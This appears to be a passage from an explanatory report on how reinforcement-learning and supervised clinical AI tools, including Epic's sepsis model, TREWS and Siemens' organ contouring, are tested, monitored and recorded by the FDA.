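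If UpDoc uses a typical commercial language model, that model was probably trained in part with a reward learned from people's ratings. The reward would then affect how the software talks to patients, while the clinician's plan determines the dose. It is unclear how much of this the FDA reviewed. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's description of its product, unless the language model falls outside what the FDA cleared or the agency defines such devices more narrowly.

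Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, uses up to 22 measurements to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, and places the patient in one of four risk groups. It doesn't recommend treatment. Akhil Bhargava and colleagues published the development study in 2024. In an external group of 698 patients, the software gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it about 81% of the time. The study didn't test whether patients fared better when doctors saw the score.

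### Reinforcement learning in a product that draws outlines

A limited search of makers' websites and FDA records found no authorised device that recommends treatment and whose maker says it uses RL or a learned reward. The search did find one product that uses RL for another purpose. Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion Organs RT outlines healthy organs on scans so that radiotherapy planners can avoid them. The company's *Automatic contouring with Organs RT* describes a deep RL network that first finds the region of the scan containing the organ, and a second network that then draws the outline within it.

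Siemens doesn't describe the reward. In research on a similar task, Florin Ghesu and colleagues at the company trained a network to move through a scan in small steps, rewarding each step that brought it closer to a point an expert had marked. If the product works the same way, its reward depends on a measurable distance rather than a judgement about which outcomes matter most.

Siemens could test the finished product like any other outlining software, even though it uses RL to find the organ, because the correct outline can be determined from the scan. In the clearance documents that the FDA (2025) released, the company reports testing the outlining algorithm on 579 CT cases. One measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. If the software and an expert each outline 100 millilitres of liver and 90 of those millilitres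 overlap, the score is 0.9.

Siemens describes the algorithm in those documents only as "deep learning" and says the models are locked. Anyone searching FDA summaries for "reinforcement learning" would probably miss this product and could miss others like it. The FDA cleared the product again in April 2026 (FDA, 2026).

### A supervised model that failed after release

Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis. The model was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest machine learning methods, which adds up weighted risk factors. Epic trained it by supervised learning on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and kept its details private. Hospitals began using it without an FDA review.

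In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so a hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

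Zusterzeel and colleagues use the case, without naming Epic, to argue that makers and hospitals must keep checking software after release. They also describe how a prediction can depend on what doctors do. A model may learn that patients tested for Lyme disease are more likely to have it, since doctors order the test when they suspect the disease. If a hospital starts testing everyone, a test order no longer helps predict who has the disease.

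The Epic model seems to have had a similar weakness. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how its accuracy depended on timing. When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with and without sepsis correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from information that became available once doctors suspected an infection.

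A model that copies treatment decisions could fail in the same way. One order from a doctor is a good predictor of the next, so the model could agree with doctors very often on held-out records and still be useless when a doctor has not yet noticed the patient's problem. Sepsis ImmunoScore partly avoids this failure because it has a narrower purpose. Bhargava and colleagues studied it in patients for whom a doctor had already ordered a blood culture.

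STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the definition of sepsis used in training, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital may end up with a different model, in which case good results at one hospital are weaker evidence of how well the model works at another.

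Despite the Michigan results, the original model may be useful in some hospitals. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital, where doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for only one of two groups. Patients in that group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). The alerts may have worked there because a pharmacist was ready to act on them, and because the patients had just arrived, so doctors had less time to form their own suspicions.

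### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Hospitals also use models that no company sells. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a sepsis alert called TREWS and introduced it at five hospitals before the company Bayesian Health took it up. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That would be a large benefit, but clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may have been faster to confirm alerts for patients whose infection was obvious and easier to treat, or slower when they were busy with several emergencies.

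A hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids the problem of moving the model to a new site. But it has fewer patients to test the model on, so detecting a gradual decline in performance could take years.

Zusterzeel and colleagues divide the evaluation of such a tool into four steps. The developer tests it on past records, runs it silently on live data, lets clinicians use it while checking how they respond, and then keeps monitoring it. Live data reach a model differently from stored data, so the silent run can reveal problems that a test on past records won't, such as a laboratory result that arrives six hours late. Updates to a hospital's record system can also break the model's connection to its inputs.

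Many hospitals do less than this. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Most got their models from the company that supplied their record system, so the Epic case is more typical than TREWS.

Scott Gottlieb's proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* for separate rules for academic medical centres responds to part of this problem, and three experts who spoke to RAPS supported it. It makes sense for hospitals with statisticians and engineers who can test a model silently and monitor it afterwards. It would do less for a small hospital that borrows such a model, because the proposal is for models that the centres both develop and use. The small hospital would have different patients and probably nobody with the time to check how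 the model performs on them.

### What is missing from the record

RL treatment software may be scarce on the list because few makers have applied or because the FDA has turned many of them down. If 1,000 makers of supervised products and three makers of RL products applied, and the FDA authorised both groups at the same 90% rate, the list would contain 900 supervised products and probably two or three that use RL. The same list could result if 20 RL makers had applied and the FDA had turned down 17 of them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth because the FDA seldom makes rejected or withdrawn submissions public.

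Some evidence suggests that few developers have applied for authorisation. Much of the work on RL for sepsis has gone no further than tests on past patient records, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes an RL insulin controller that researchers had evaluated on virtual patients. The trials at the University of Virginia suggest that some groups are moving beyond this stage, but a company would usually want results from patients before it applied to sell a dosing system.

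Some products never reach the FDA for other reasons. The Bipartisan Policy Center says in *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) that some makers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation, while others design theirs to stay outside the agency's authority, for instance by presenting them as wellness products. A simple model that lists treatment options may also be exempt. If so, a count of authorised devices will omit the imitation-learned models that should be easiest to approve, and so understate how common such models are.

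The list also leaves out some FDA-authorised devices. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and the summaries omit most of what a maker may submit. The FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices that contain large language models, and encourages makers to mention them. Makers could report the training method and the source of any reward in the same place, but the FDA has not announced a tag for either.

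Basic facts about testing are often unpublished. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of the devices it studied had no published demographic information about the patients in their studies, although makers may have given some of it to the FDA privately. Alshahrani cites a study by Windecker and colleagues that found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), but nobody can work out whether that rate differs between imitation and RL without knowing how developers trained each device. Even with that information, there are probably too few RL products on the market for a fair comparison.
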